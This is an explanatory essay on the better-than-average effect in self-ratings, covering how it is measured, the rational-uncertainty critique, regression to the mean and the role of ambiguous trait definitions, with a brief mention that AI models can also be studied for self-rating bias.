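# Self-enhancement in self-ratings of relative performance and how it varies with feedback visibility

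## What it means to rate yourself above others

When psychologists ask people to compare themselves with their peers, most people rate themselves better than average. The best-known example is a questionnaire from the College Board, which runs the SAT, a US college admissions test. About a million high school seniors rated themselves on it in 1976–77, and 60% put themselves above average in athletics, 70% in leadership and 85% in getting along with others. Writers usually cite these figures second-hand. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, a review of the whole literature, take them from an earlier review by Alicke and Govorun.

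The order of the three is consistent with social psychologists' proposal that people generally overrate themselves more when results are harder to see. Athletics produces results that anyone can see, such as a stopwatch reading or a place on the team. Leadership produces fewer. Getting along with others produces almost none, and as Zell and colleagues note, social norms discourage people from giving even close friends negative feedback.

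Three items are too few to establish such a rule. They have only six possible orders, so chance alone would produce the predicted one a sixth of the time. Sport also differs from sociability in ways other than visibility. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy class getting along with others as an easy domain and argue that people tend to rank themselves too high on easy things, whether or not anyone can see the result.

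The Higher Education Research Institute holds national norms from another survey that year, showing the share of men entering American colleges in autumn 1976 who rated themselves above average on each of 22 qualities. Understanding of others was high, at 61.4%, as the College Board figures would suggest. But athletic ability (51.7%) ranked above leadership (47.2%), as did academic ability (51.5%), on which schools had been grading these men for years. Only 34.5% rated themselves above average in popularity. Comparing artistic ability (20.1%), leadership and understanding of others would appear to support an explanation based on visibility, while comparing popularity, leadership and athletic ability would appear to support the opposite. The figures cover only men, and a share under half does not mean that the group rated itself below average, because the share excludes men who rated themselves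 average. Still, the order of the College Board items depends a good deal on which three items people quote.

It is also unclear how many of the College Board students were wrong. SAT-takers choose to sit the test, and the Educational Policy Institute's *SDQ Report* (2024) warns that they do not represent all high school seniors. A student who took "average" to mean the average teenager rather than the average test-taker may have been right to claim above-average leadership ability.

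Selection cannot fully explain these ratings, though. Myers reports in *How Do I Love Me?* that 0% of the students rated themselves below average in getting along with others, while 60% put themselves in the top 10% and 25% in the top 1%. If a quarter of the test-takers really were in the top 1% of some wider population, test-takers could make up at most 4% of that population. According to the Educational Policy Institute, about 60% of high school graduates take the SAT. That figure comes from a later period, but no plausible correction would reduce it to 4%.

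Accounts differ slightly even on the basic numbers. Myers gives 829,000 students rather than a million. The College Board's *College Bound Seniors, 1974-75* (1975) counts about a million seniors in the whole testing programme, which included the questionnaire, so the smaller number may be those who filled it in. Myers also reaches 85% by adding the 60% to the 25%, which works only if the 60% excludes the students who placed themselves in the top 1%. None of this undermines the finding that students rated themselves too highly on getting along with others, but it does mean that the survey is decent evidence of inflation and weak evidence about its cause.

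### Scores, ranks and groups

The phrase "thinks she is better than she is" can describe several different errors. For example, a student might score 6 out of 10 on a quiz but believe she scored 7, and rank 40th in a year group of 100 but believe she ranks 25th.

Her extra point is overestimation, the belief that she performed better than her actual score shows. Her fifteen extra places are overplacement, the belief that she ranks higher among others than she does. Moore and Healy, who use these two terms, count a belief as overplacement only if it exceeds the person's actual rank, so a student who correctly thinks she beat most of the class has not overplaced herself.

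The two errors can part company. Suppose that the same student still believes she scored 7, but also believes that the quiz was easy and that most of her classmates scored 8. She now overestimates her score and places herself too low. Moore and Healy report that this mixture is common on hard tasks, and that on easy ones people tend to underestimate their scores while overplacing themselves. A researcher who measures only scores and a researcher who measures only ranks could therefore study the same students and come away with opposite conclusions about their modesty. (Psychologists also use "overconfidence" for a third thing, excessive certainty that one's estimate is right, which can go with a high estimate or a low one.)

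The better-than-average effect is the tendency of a group to rate its members, on average, above the average peer on a desirable quality. If the student in 40th place out of 100 were asked only whether she is above average, she would correctly say yes, and her answer would not reveal her fifteen-place error. If 85 of the 100 students said yes, some of them would have to be wrong, but we could not tell which ones from their answers.

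Whether most people can be above average depends on what "average" means. No more than half of a group can score above the median, the middle score, but most members can score above the mean. If nine students score 8 and one scores 0, the mean is 7.2 and nine in ten are above it. Scores for getting along with others could follow this pattern if most people manage it and a few are very bad at it. The wording of the question therefore matters, and psychologists ask it in several ways, each of which misses something.

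With those cautions, the effect is about as well documented as anything in social psychology. Zell and colleagues pooled 124 published articles with more than 950,000 participants and found it robust, with little sign that journals had inflated it by publishing only positive results. The opposite pattern also occurs. In the worse-than-average effect, a group's members rate themselves, on average, below the average peer. Moore and Small (2007) list juggling, coping with the death of a loved one, and the chances of living past 100 as cases where people rate themselves below average. Juggling is a very visible skill, but coping with grief is mostly hidden, which counts against the idea that invisibility alone is enough to push ratings up.

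### The result and the motive behind it

Self-enhancement is rating oneself higher than the evidence warrants. Researchers can establish it by comparing self-ratings with the evidence. The wish to think well of oneself is called the self-enhancement motive, and an inflated rating may or may not come from it. Psychologists often use "self-enhancement" for both the inflated rating and the motive, which makes it easy to treat every inflated rating as vanity.

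Zell and colleagues cite evidence for the motive, including studies in which people discounted unfavourable feedback more often than favourable feedback and remembered good facts about their past better than bad ones. They also note that some people avoid objective measures of themselves altogether. But they attribute the better-than-average effect to several causes, some of which don't involve this motive.

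Social psychologist David Dunning and his co-authors compare cycling and juggling in Scientific American's *Picture Imperfect*. When people compare themselves with other cyclists, they tend to think about how easily they ride and forget that others ride easily too, so they rate themselves above average. With juggling, they think about how badly they juggle and forget that nearly everyone else juggles badly too, so they rate themselves below average. A wish to feel superior could explain the cycling ratings but not easily the juggling ratings, while neglect of other people's abilities explains both.

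Missing information can also lead people to overrate themselves. Dunning and his co-authors imagine someone who tries to make English words from the letters of "spontaneous" and finds 50. That may seem like a good number, but the letters yield more than 1,300 words, and she cannot notice the ones that did not occur to her. She may well overrate her performance even if she has no stake in how well she did.

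Making a clear result visible would lower inflated self-ratings either by restraining people's motive to rate themselves highly or by giving them information they lacked. A drop in ratings when results become visible therefore would not by itself show that vanity had raised them.

### Three meanings of "visible"

The visibility claim is that, among qualities people find equally desirable and equally easy, the average self-rating exceeds what the evidence warrants by a larger margin when results are harder to see. Evidence that people overrate their athletic ability is consistent with this claim, provided that they overrate their sociability more. The claim does not cover the worse-than-average effect. Clear results should bring an inflated rating down to what the evidence warrants, but there is no obvious reason for them to push it below that level.

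A claim of self-enhancement is also a claim about bias, which people easily confuse with accuracy. Bias is how far self-ratings lie above or below actual performance on average, while accuracy is how well they track who scores higher. If every student in a class believes she scored exactly one point more than she did, the ratings are biased but still rank the students correctly.

Much of the evidence that people cite for the visibility claim concerns how accurate self-ratings are, not how inflated they are. In the *Scientific American* article, self-ratings in athletics correlate 0.47 with actual performance, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation falls to 0.17 for interpersonal skills and 0.04 for managerial competence. Dunning and his co-authors attribute the difference to feedback, which is constant and clear from a coach but late and vague in an office. This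 reasonably explains why athletes know better who is good, but it doesn't show whether they flatter themselves less. The two measures also don't match closely here. Accuracy is lowest for managerial competence, but the College Board students made their highest claims about getting along with others, not about leadership.

The larger trouble is the word "visible", which covers at least three conditions.

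Some traits are more ambiguous than others, meaning that raters have more freedom to choose which behaviours count towards them. Everyone agrees on what counts as a faster mile, but one driver may take "good driving" to mean quick reactions and another may take it to mean courtesy. Each can then claim to be the better driver and be right by her own definition.

A self-rating is checkable if someone else could establish whether it is true or false (psychologists often call this "verifiability"). Checkability could matter because a boast that others can expose is risky, and the risk may affect what people are willing to say more than what they privately believe. Some claim that people inflate moral traits most, and one explanation is that outsiders can seldom check those traits.

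The rater may also have seen the results. Feedback received means results the rater has been shown, not just results that could be checked. A surgeon who has never looked at her hospital's records of her complications has a checkable record but has received no feedback from it.

The student with the quiz shows that any one of these conditions can be missing while the other two hold. Suppose she leaves the room before anyone has marked her quiz. The answer key fixes what a good score is, and the teacher can check any claim she makes, but she has only a feeling about how she did. Now suppose the teacher hands back the only copy, and she reads her mark and throws the paper away before anyone records it. The definition is still fixed and she has her feedback, but if she tells a friend that she scored 8, the friend can't check. Finally, suppose the teacher gives her a mark for "contribution to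 class" and posts it on the wall. She has feedback and anyone can check the mark, but she can still insist that she contributes more than most, arguing that good questions count for more than frequent answers. Anyone who called her result "visible" or "hidden" would therefore have to say in which sense.

A survey cannot easily separate the effects of clear definitions, checkability and feedback, because they tend to occur together in ordinary life. Sport has rules, spectators and a scoreboard. Getting along with others has no agreed definition, so an outsider can hardly prove anybody wrong or give them a clear result. Separating the conditions takes an experiment that changes one and leaves the others alone. A researcher could test ambiguity by giving everyone the same definition, checkability by telling people that someone will verify their answers, and feedback by showing them their scores.

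Language models, agents and AI judges can also rate their own ability. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it can answer questions in ordinary language, including questions about itself. An agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching the web or running code. An AI judge is a model that people use to grade answers, sometimes including its own. These systems can rate themselves on anything from doing sums, which have one right answer, to being "helpful", which is loosely defined. Researchers can therefore vary how the ability is defined, whether the rating may be checked and what feedback the system gets, much as they would with people. Because self-enhancement is identified by comparing ratings with evidence, researchers can look for it without first deciding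 whether a machine wants to think well of itself.

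## How inflated self-ratings are measured

For most qualities, such as considerateness, there is little evidence to check a self-rating against. Psychologists therefore usually study a whole group at once. They ask each member how she compares with the average member, and if the answers are high overall, they infer that some of the group are overrating themselves. Most of what we know about the better-than-average effect rests on this inference, which is weaker than it appears.

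### Four ways to ask

Researchers ask for self-ratings in four main ways. For each, the table gives a typical wording, the number of samples, and the average effect that Zell and colleagues found.

| Method | Sample question | Samples | Average effect (dz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "How considerate are you compared with the average student?" (1 = much less, 4 = about the same, 7 = much more) | 120 | 0.91 |
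| Indirect | "How considerate are you?" and, separately, "How considerate is the average student?" | 102 | 0.70 |
| Forced choice | "Are you an above-average or a below-average teacher?" | 7 | 1.00 |
| Percentile | "What percentage of students drive less safely than you?" | 45 | 0.62 |

Another 17 samples used more than one method and averaged 0.65. The average across all 291 samples was 0.78.

These figures are standardised effect sizes, which put answers from different scales into a common unit. When people answer on a single scale, the formula is:

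dz = (average self-rating − midpoint of the scale) ÷ standard deviation of the self-ratings

The indirect method produces two ratings per person, one of herself and one of the average peer. Zell and colleagues subtract the peer rating from the self-rating, then divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how widely they vary.

In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, for example, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) repeated a famous 1981 study of drivers by Svenson. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant average, 387 American drivers rated their own safety at 5.50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.08. The effect size is therefore (5.50 − 4) ÷ 1.08, or 1.39. Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 or more large.

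If answers follow a bell curve, a dz of 0.78 means that about 78% of people put themselves above the midpoint, but it does not measure how far above. If two groups both average 5 on the seven-point scale, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, their effect sizes are 1.0 and 0.5, although both groups placed themselves one point too high. This complicates comparisons between visible and hidden qualities. Slow runners generally know that they are slow, so self-ratings of running should vary widely, and dz could be smaller for running than for kindness even if people inflated both by the same number of points. Such differences in spread may explain some of the gap that Zell and colleagues found between personality traits (0.89) and abilities (0.51).

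Direct questions produce larger effects than indirect ones, probably because indirect questions ask about the average peer separately, which makes people less likely to neglect that peer. The order of the indirect questions also seems to matter. The average effect was 0.83 in studies that varied the order and 0.59 in the rest.

The forced-choice figure is the highest but the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.57. One of its seven samples is a survey of faculty at the University of Nebraska, 94% of whom rated themselves above-average teachers. A forced choice gives people who think they are about average no way to say so.

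Svenson's percentile scale had the same flaw, because a driver who felt average had to choose either 41–50% or 51–60%. Koppel and colleagues gave this scale to some drivers, and 91% put their skill in the upper half. Other drivers got a version with an extra option, "50% (average)". About 15% of them chose it, and 78% put their skill in the upper half. The extra option made little difference to safety ratings (93% against 91%).

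Zell and colleagues still consider the percentile method the least ambiguous of the four, because no more than half of a group can be above the median.

### Studies that never appeared

Zell and colleagues pooled only published articles. Journals like striking results, so if studies that found nothing stayed in drawers, 0.78 is too high.

Two of the checks for publication bias rely on the fact that small studies vary more by chance than large ones. On a graph of effect against study size, the results should form a symmetrical funnel, wide among the small studies and narrow among the large ones. If journals had rejected small studies with weak effects, one side of the funnel would be thin. Egger's test measures how lopsided the funnel is. A procedure called trim-and-fill adds imaginary studies to the thin side until the two sides balance, then recalculates the average effect.

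The funnel plot was asymmetric in the opposite direction from what publication bias would produce, and trim-and-fill added 106 studies and raised the average to 1.16. Much of this was due to five very large samples, two of which supplied more than 800,000 of the 965,307 participants. Without those five, Egger's test showed no significant asymmetry and trim-and-fill gave an average of 0.87.

Zell and colleagues also used selection models, which assume that journals favour statistically significant results and estimate what the average would have been otherwise. Most versions gave an average between 0.70 and 0.76. The harshest version, which assumes a severe preference for significant results in the expected direction, gave 0.50. Under that assumption, the direct method fell only from 0.91 to 0.74, but the percentile method fell from 0.62 to 0.21. The percentile method therefore has the least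 secure average, although its answers are the easiest to interpret. Koppel and colleagues provide some reassurance, because they committed to their methods in advance and still found large effects on percentile scales, at least for driving.

Even if publication bias is small, 0.78 is an average of very different results. By the usual measure, 99.6% of the variation between samples reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. I wouldn't use 0.78 to predict the effect for any particular quality.

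### When a majority above average is no mistake

Most drivers can do better than the mean, as can most people taking a quiz. If nine drivers have no accidents in a year and a tenth has ten, the mean is one accident per driver, and nine of the ten did better than that. Asking people to compare themselves with the median avoids this problem.

A deeper objection applies even when people are asked to compare themselves with the median. Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue in *Overconfidence?* that most people can place themselves above the median without anyone having reasoned badly, as long as people are unsure how good they are. Their example has three kinds of driver, but two are enough to show how it works.

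Imagine 100 drivers, half of them good and half bad. A good driver has a 10% chance of an accident each year and a bad driver has a 50% chance. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows which kind of driver she is. After one year, the expected results are:

| | No accident | Accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good drivers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Bad drivers | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

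A driver who has had no accident knows that she is one of 70 such drivers, 45 of whom are good, so she should put her chance of being good at 45/70, or 64%. If a researcher asks whether she is in the better half, she should say yes. The other 69 should say the same, so 70% of the group will claim a place in the top 50%.

The 30 drivers who had accidents should each believe they have a 5/30, or 17%, chance of being good drivers. The average belief across all 100 drivers is then (70 × 64% + 30 × 17%) / 100, or exactly 50% before rounding, which matches the actual share of good drivers. The share who answer "yes" doesn't match it, because drivers can answer "yes" whether they are 64% or 100% sure.

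Twenty-five of the 70 are still wrong, since they are bad drivers who got lucky. But they made the best use of the information they had, and we don't need vanity to explain their answers. In *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), Benoît and Dubra conclude that better-than-average data alone cannot show overconfidence.

The example poses a problem for the visibility claim. If the drivers could see twenty years of their results instead of one, nearly all would learn which kind they were, and the share claiming to be in the better half would fall from 70% towards 50%. As social psychologists predict, above-average claims would become less common as results became more visible, even though the drivers were never biased.

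The direction of the effect depends on most drivers having no accidents. If most drivers had an accident, most would rationally place themselves in the worse half.

### Tests that allow for uncertainty

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, worked out which tests avoid the objection. The simplest requires knowing how sure people are. Suppose a share *x* of a group each believe there is a probability of at least *q* that they are in the top *y* of the group. If their beliefs are sound, at least *q* × *x* of the group should be in the top *y*, so *q* × *x* cannot be larger than *y*.

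The drivers pass, because 0.64 × 0.70 is 0.45, which is less than 0.50. The Nebraska professors might pass too, but we can't tell without knowing how sure they were of their ratings. If the 94% who claimed to be above average were each only 51% sure of it, the product would be 0.48. If they were each 60% sure, it would be 0.56, and at least some of them would have to be overconfident.

In Svenson's study, 82.5% of American drivers placed their skill in the top 30%. Even if each of them thought this only 50% likely, the average probability across the whole sample would be at least 0.41, well above the 0.30 expected if drivers judged their chances accurately. Benoît and colleagues accept this as overplacement if drivers who place themselves in the top 30% think it at least 50% likely, and if we can trust answers that nobody was paid to get right.

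They call the 50% condition plausible but not certain, because it isn't clear what people mean when they rank themselves. For example, a woman might think there is a 45% chance that her IQ is 80, a 45% chance that it is 110 and a 10% chance that it is 115. By her own estimate, she is probably above the median of 100, but her expected IQ is 97. She could honestly call herself either above or below average.

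Researchers who know how people actually ranked can apply a stricter test. Of the people who are at least 60% sure they will finish in the top half, at least 60% should do so, allowing for chance. If everyone in a group states their probability of finishing in the top half, the average should be 50%.

Benoît and colleagues tried these tests on easy quizzes. In their first experiment, 129 people saw sample questions and then chose whether to try for a $10 prize by betting on their rank in the quiz or on drawing a blue chip from a bag. When the draw offered a 50% chance of winning, 74% bet instead that they would place in the top half. When it offered a 60% chance, 64% still did. Rational people could have made both sets of choices.

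The results for the top 30% were harder to explain as rational. About 52% of participants preferred a bet that they would place in the top 30% to a draw with a 50% chance of winning, so at least half of those who preferred the bet should have placed there. Only 33% did, and a rational group would do that badly by chance less than 1% of the time.

The researchers also tested for a self-enhancement motive by telling some participants that the quiz measured intelligence, and that intelligent people earn more and live longer. These participants were no more likely to bet on themselves than those told only that they would be solving puzzles.

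In the second experiment, 74 students stated their probability of finishing in the top half, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. The average was 67%, when it should have been 50%, or at most about 52% given how the researchers rounded the options.

This is good evidence of overplacement, with some reservations. Both quizzes were easy, and people may simply enjoy betting on themselves. The stakes were also low, since a student in the second experiment who overstated her chances by 30 percentage points would lose less than 54 cents on average. Benoît and colleagues cite two other sound tests that found overplacement and two that did not, one of them by Moore and Healy. Nobody knows how much of the 0.78 would remain in such tests, because most of the studies behind it never asked people how sure they were.

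### Outside yardsticks

When people's performance is scored, researchers can compare self-ratings with the scores instead of relying on a group's combined answers. But a test may not measure what the rater had in mind. Someone who calls herself intelligent may be thinking of her judgment about people, and a low score on a vocabulary quiz won't prove her wrong. Luck also affects scores, especially on short tests. Chess ratings avoid much of this because they draw on many games, though few other abilities have such a good measure. A study described by UCLA Anderson Review used chess ratings as the benchmark for 3,088 tournament players.

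Researchers who study kindness or sociability usually have to rely on ratings by observers or peers. *Social Perception of Self-Enhancement Bias and Error* gives the example of Enzo, who rates his own intelligence 8 out of 10 and other people's 5. His peers rate his intelligence 7. Measured against their rating, Enzo is right that he is smarter than others but overrates himself by one point.

But Enzo may be right and his peers wrong. Peers see only part of someone's life. Friends may be generous, rivals may be harsh, and two peers with the same opinion of someone may give different scores. Asking more peers evens out some of these differences but doesn't help if they all miss the same thing. Social skill is particularly hard to measure. Heck and Brown, who compared people's claims about it with their claims about general intelligence, discuss the obstacles to measuring it through self-reports.

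Objective measures for checking self-ratings are therefore poorest for qualities that are hard to observe, where the visibility claim predicts the most inflation. Researchers can still ask people to compare themselves with an average peer, but that method is open to Benoît and Dubra's objection.

When a usable yardstick does exist, psychologists Patrick Heck and Joachim Krueger suggest sorting people by whether they claim to be above average and whether they are. Here is their classification, filled in with the 100 drivers from the earlier example:

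| | Really above average | Not above average |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be above average | Hit: 45 | False alarm: 25 |
| Does not claim to be | Miss: 5 | Correct rejection: 25 |

Seventy drivers claim to be better than average, but only the 25 false alarms are wrong. When Heck and Krueger applied the scheme to real participants in 2015, about half claimed to be better than average, and only a minority did so wrongly. Zell and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that most people overestimate themselves. Both descriptions may be right, since people can overestimate themselves and still be above average.

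The classification shows who is wrong, but not whether they reasoned badly. The drivers in the table were perfectly rational, yet they produced five times as many false alarms as misses.

### Inflated ratings in the right order

A yardstick allows researchers to measure both bias and accuracy, and the two can give opposite verdicts. Suppose that five people take a test marked out of 10, and consider two sets of self-ratings they might give:

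| Person | Actual score | Inflated but ordered | Unbiased but disordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The inflated ratings are all two points too high, but their correlation with the actual scores is 1. The disordered ratings are right on average but have a correlation of 0 with the scores, so they can't be used to tell who did well.

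Many studies report only the correlation between self-rated ability and measured performance. Zell and colleagues cite a synthesis of 22 meta-analyses in which this correlation averaged 0.29. That indicates modest accuracy, but it does not show whether people overrated, underrated or correctly rated themselves on average.

### Low scorers and regression to the mean

The best-known claim about inflated self-ratings is probably the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999, Kruger and Dunning asked people to rank themselves on various skills. Those in the lower quarters overestimated their rank, while those in the top quarter underestimated it. Kruger and Dunning concluded that people who lack a skill fail to notice that they lack it.

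Part of this pattern would appear even if low scorers were no worse than others at judging themselves. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, which is called regression to the mean. Krueger and Heck, in *The End of Overconfidence*, illustrate this with 5,000 simulated cases. True scores and self-estimates both average 50, so there is no overall inflation. Both have a standard deviation of 15, and the correlation between them is 0.55. Someone with a true score of 20, which is 30 points below average, will typically estimate her score at 50 − (0.55 × 30), or 33.5. Someone with a true score of 80 will typically estimate 66.5. The low scorer looks conceited and the high scorer modest, even though the simulation assumes only that people know their own scores imperfectly.

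Estimates of other people regress even further in the simulation, because people know less about others than about themselves. The person who scored 20 would typically guess that others scored 44, so she would overestimate her own score but still place herself below them.

Luck in the test adds to the problem, because the bottom quarter on any quiz includes some capable people who scored below their usual level, and their higher self-ratings may be fair. Benoît and colleagues note that in 2002 other psychologists raised this effect, known as regression to the mean, as an objection to Kruger and Dunning's finding, and that Kruger and Dunning dispute the objection.

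Regression alone can't fully explain inflated self-ratings. The low scorer in the simulation still estimates that she is below 50, but Zell and colleagues cite evidence that real people in the bottom quarter tend to think they are above average. Something else must be raising the ratings, and it is still unclear whether it raises everyone's or mainly those of the unskilled.

To keep luck from distorting the comparison, researchers can group people by their scores on one test and check their predictions against another. Benoît and colleagues did this in their second experiment, using a five-question practice quiz. Of the 31 students who got all five questions right, 71% finished in the top half of the main quiz, which matched their average prediction. Of the 36 who got three or four right, only about 40% finished in the top half, though they had predicted nearly 70%.

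Benoît and colleagues take this as support for Kruger and Dunning. Bad luck on the practice quiz can't explain it, because capable students who had been unlucky should have recovered on the main one. But the same result could also occur if weaker students were no more biased than the rest. The whole group's predictions averaged 17 points too high. If everyone's were inflated by that much, regression to the mean would lower the best students' predictions to about the right level and raise the weaker students' even further. The experiment also provides little evidence about the least skilled students, because only seven students got fewer than three practice questions right.

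### What a sound test needs

Researchers can avoid some of these problems fairly easily by asking for probabilities instead of a yes or no and by having participants compare themselves with each other. Koppel and colleagues asked drivers to compare themselves with everyone in their state, so we can't rule out that the people who signed up really were safer than most. Researchers can also score the same quality that people rated, group people by their scores on a separate test, and report the average error alongside the correlation. Paying for accuracy is sensible too, although Zell and colleagues cite research in which financial incentives failed to remove the inflation.

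Another method is to use tasks that don't depend on skill. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* describes a study of 942 American adults on tasks where performance was ostensibly random. People who accept that a task is random have no good reason to expect to beat others at it, so private knowledge of their own ability can't justify a high rating. People who were confident on one of these tasks tended to be confident on the others. This suggests that some people are generally more overconfident than others, but it doesn't measure how inflated ratings are on average, and the method can't be used for driving or kindness.

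A test of the visibility claim also has to separate inflated self-ratings from ignorance about one's own performance. Average stated probabilities can do this. In a rational group that understands the task, people's stated chances of being in the top half average 50%, however much they know about themselves. If a group's average fell from 67% to 50% once people could see their results, we would know that visibility had removed real inflation. A fall from 70% to 50% in the share of people claiming to be above average would not show this, because ignorance alone could have produced the 70%.

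## Traits whose meaning the rater can choose

A student who rates her own leadership must first decide what counts as leadership, because the questionnaire doesn't define it. She might count making quick decisions or getting quiet people to talk. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (2002), in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation*, a reprint of a 1989 paper, argue that this freedom helps produce the better-than-average effect. They cite the College Board survey, in which only 2% of students rated themselves below average in leadership, compared with 6% in athletic ability, which is less open to interpretation.

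Many traits cover a wide range of behaviours, and nothing fixes how much each behaviour counts. People differ in which of these behaviours they do well. On this argument, each person gives most weight to what she does well and judges other people by the same weights, so everyone in a group can be above average by her own definition.

Take four drivers, each with a score out of 10 for caution and another for quick reactions:

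| Driver | Caution | Reactions | What she counts as good driving | Her score by that definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 3 | Caution | 9 |
| Beth | 8 | 4 | Caution | 8 |
| Carla | 4 | 8 | Reactions | 8 |
| Dina | 3 | 9 | Reactions | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | | 8.5 |

All four are right to call themselves better than the average driver, who scores 6 on each skill. If they all used caution as the standard, Carla and Dina would have to rate themselves below average.

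Suppose that a trait covers *k* unrelated skills and that everyone rates herself only on her best one. The share of people who are above the median by their own definition is then 1 − (1/2)^*k*, and the average person's percentile is 100 × *k*/(*k* + 1). With two skills, 75% of people are above the median and the average person is at the 67th percentile. With four, 94% are above the median and the average person is at the 80th percentile. Honest people could therefore give answers as lopsided as those in the famous surveys. But real skills tend to be correlated. An alert driver probably checks her mirrors too, for example. The more closely the skills are related, the less choosing among them raises people's ratings.

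Most evidence that people weight traits in their own favour comes from asking them what a trait means. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, describe earlier research in which people who called themselves ambitious and persistent thought those qualities more important in a leader than other people did, and friendly people thought the same of friendliness. McElwee and Dunning (1995), in *Idiosyncratic trait definitions*, found similar links in five studies. For example, people who described themselves as dominant tended to emphasise the desirable side of dominance.

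People can define a trait in a way that favors them without being vain. Someone who believes that friendliness makes a good leader may have worked at being friendly for that reason. And as Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman point out, a driver in Boston faces different demands from a driver in the countryside, so the two may learn different ideas of good driving.

### Using someone else's list

The first two of the 1989 paper's four studies compared self-ratings on traits that can describe many behaviours with those on traits that can describe only a few. The ratings were more self-serving when the trait was more ambiguous. People showed no discernible bias on punctuality, where it is fairly clear what counts.

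Comparisons between traits are hard to interpret because ambiguous traits differ from clear ones in ways other than ambiguity. For instance, an outsider can check punctuality more easily than sensitivity, and one may be harder to achieve than the other.

The third study varied the number of criteria that people could use when rating themselves. With more criteria available, they claimed both positive and negative traits to a greater degree. A wish to look good can't easily explain the increase for negative traits. A simpler explanation for both results is that when more behaviours count towards a trait, people can more easily think of one that fits them.

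In the fourth study, some participants wrote down their evidence and criteria before rating themselves. This did not change their ratings, so they would probably have used much the same criteria anyway. Other participants had to use a list that someone else had written, and their ratings were lower and less self-serving.

This is the strongest of the four tests because nearly the only difference between the groups is who wrote the list. Both groups rate themselves on the same trait, with the same desirability and difficulty, using an explicit list. If people inflated their ratings regardless of what the trait meant, they should have rated themselves as highly with a stranger's list as with their own. The result shows that choosing the definition raises self-ratings, but not how much of the better-than-average effect comes from that choice.

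If two people define a trait differently, they should disagree about how much of it one of them has. Hayes and Dunning tested this in 1997 by comparing people's self-ratings with ratings from peers. The ratings agreed less on ambiguous traits, and agreed more when both raters had to use the same definition. This supports the idea that people define traits differently, but it is evidence about the accuracy of self-ratings rather than their bias.

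### When definitions turn self-serving

People might choose flattering definitions because they want to think well of themselves, or because their own strengths are what comes to mind. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman tried to separate these explanations by threatening the self-esteem of only some participants.

In their first study, 32 Cornell students waited for a role play in which half expected to play a therapist in front of the group and half expected only to watch. While they waited, they read about Beth, a successful therapist who was tall, the youngest in her family and good at the verbal part of the SAT, among other things. They rated how much each of six attributes had contributed to her success, then said which of the attributes they had themselves. The students who expected to play a therapist rated the attributes they shared with Beth 0.47 standard deviations more important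 than the ones they lacked. The observers showed no such preference (−0.14).

In the second study, 24 students took a word test of "integrative orientation", supposedly a fixed ability that graduate admissions tests would soon measure. Some took an easy version and were told they were in the top 15% nationally, while others took a hard version and were told they were in the bottom 30%. Then, as a favour to a graduate student, they all rated how much various attributes had helped someone's marriage last. Students who had failed the test rated attributes they had themselves as 0.67 standard deviations more helpful than attributes they lacked, compared with 0.11 for students who had succeeded.

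The students could have adjusted their descriptions of themselves rather than their ideas about success. In the third study, 20 students therefore described their personalities a week or two before taking the same word test. After the test, they rated imaginary people on qualities such as leadership and creativity on a seven-point scale. Students who had failed gave an average of 5.2 to a person who resembled them and 4.1 to a person who did not. Students who had succeeded gave averages of 4.5 and 4.6, respectively.

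The three studies agree, but they are very small, and the key comparison in each only just passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman also mention that they had planned each sample as a first wave and stopped because the predicted effects were already significant. Checking results early and stopping if they are significant produces false positives more than 5% of the time, so this is better taken as a reason for caution than as a sign of how strong the effects are, which is how they present it.

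Even if the findings hold up, motive may not work as a general explanation. The students whose self-esteem was safe showed no self-serving definitions, which the researchers found striking because earlier work had found such definitions in many domains. There was no control group that neither succeeded nor failed, so we can't tell whether failure created the bias or success removed it. If failure created it, the self-enhancement motive may explain little about how people answer a questionnaire on an ordinary day.

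### Motive when the standard is clear

Logg, Haran and Moore (2018), in *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*, tested the motive more directly in six experiments. They distinguished loose claims to be better than average from overplacement. Motivation inflated the loose claims, but its effect shrank or disappeared when the researchers made the standard of assessment more specific (Experiment 1) or defined the trait more clearly (Experiments 2 and 3). In Experiment 6, vague traits had no objective standard, which let people construct their own definitions and see themselves as better than others in their own ways. The other two experiments examined difficulty, which affected self-ratings more consistently than motivation did.

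Moore restates the result more plainly in *Who Are You Trying to Fool?*, a blog post about this research. The more important a quality is, the more people claim to be better than others at it, but only if the quality and its measurement stay vague. Many people will say they are more intelligent than others, but they overplace themselves much less when they estimate their percentile on an intelligence test they have all just taken.

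However, that comparison changes more than the trait's definition. Someone who has just taken a test has fresh information about how it went and how hard it was, and knows that her score could prove her wrong. Any of these might lower her estimate. The experiments that gave raters a clearer definition of the trait itself are better evidence about ambiguity.

In *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects*, an excerpt from his 2020 book *Perfectly Confident* published in Behavioral Scientist, Moore argues that if drivers were deluding themselves, clarifying the standards shouldn't matter, because they would go on overrating themselves by the new standard. This counts against a crude kind of self-deception, in which people believe whatever they like, but not against a motive that operates through the choice of definition. A driver might define good driving as caution because she is cautious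 and would like to be a good driver. She would lose her advantage as soon as someone else picked the definition.

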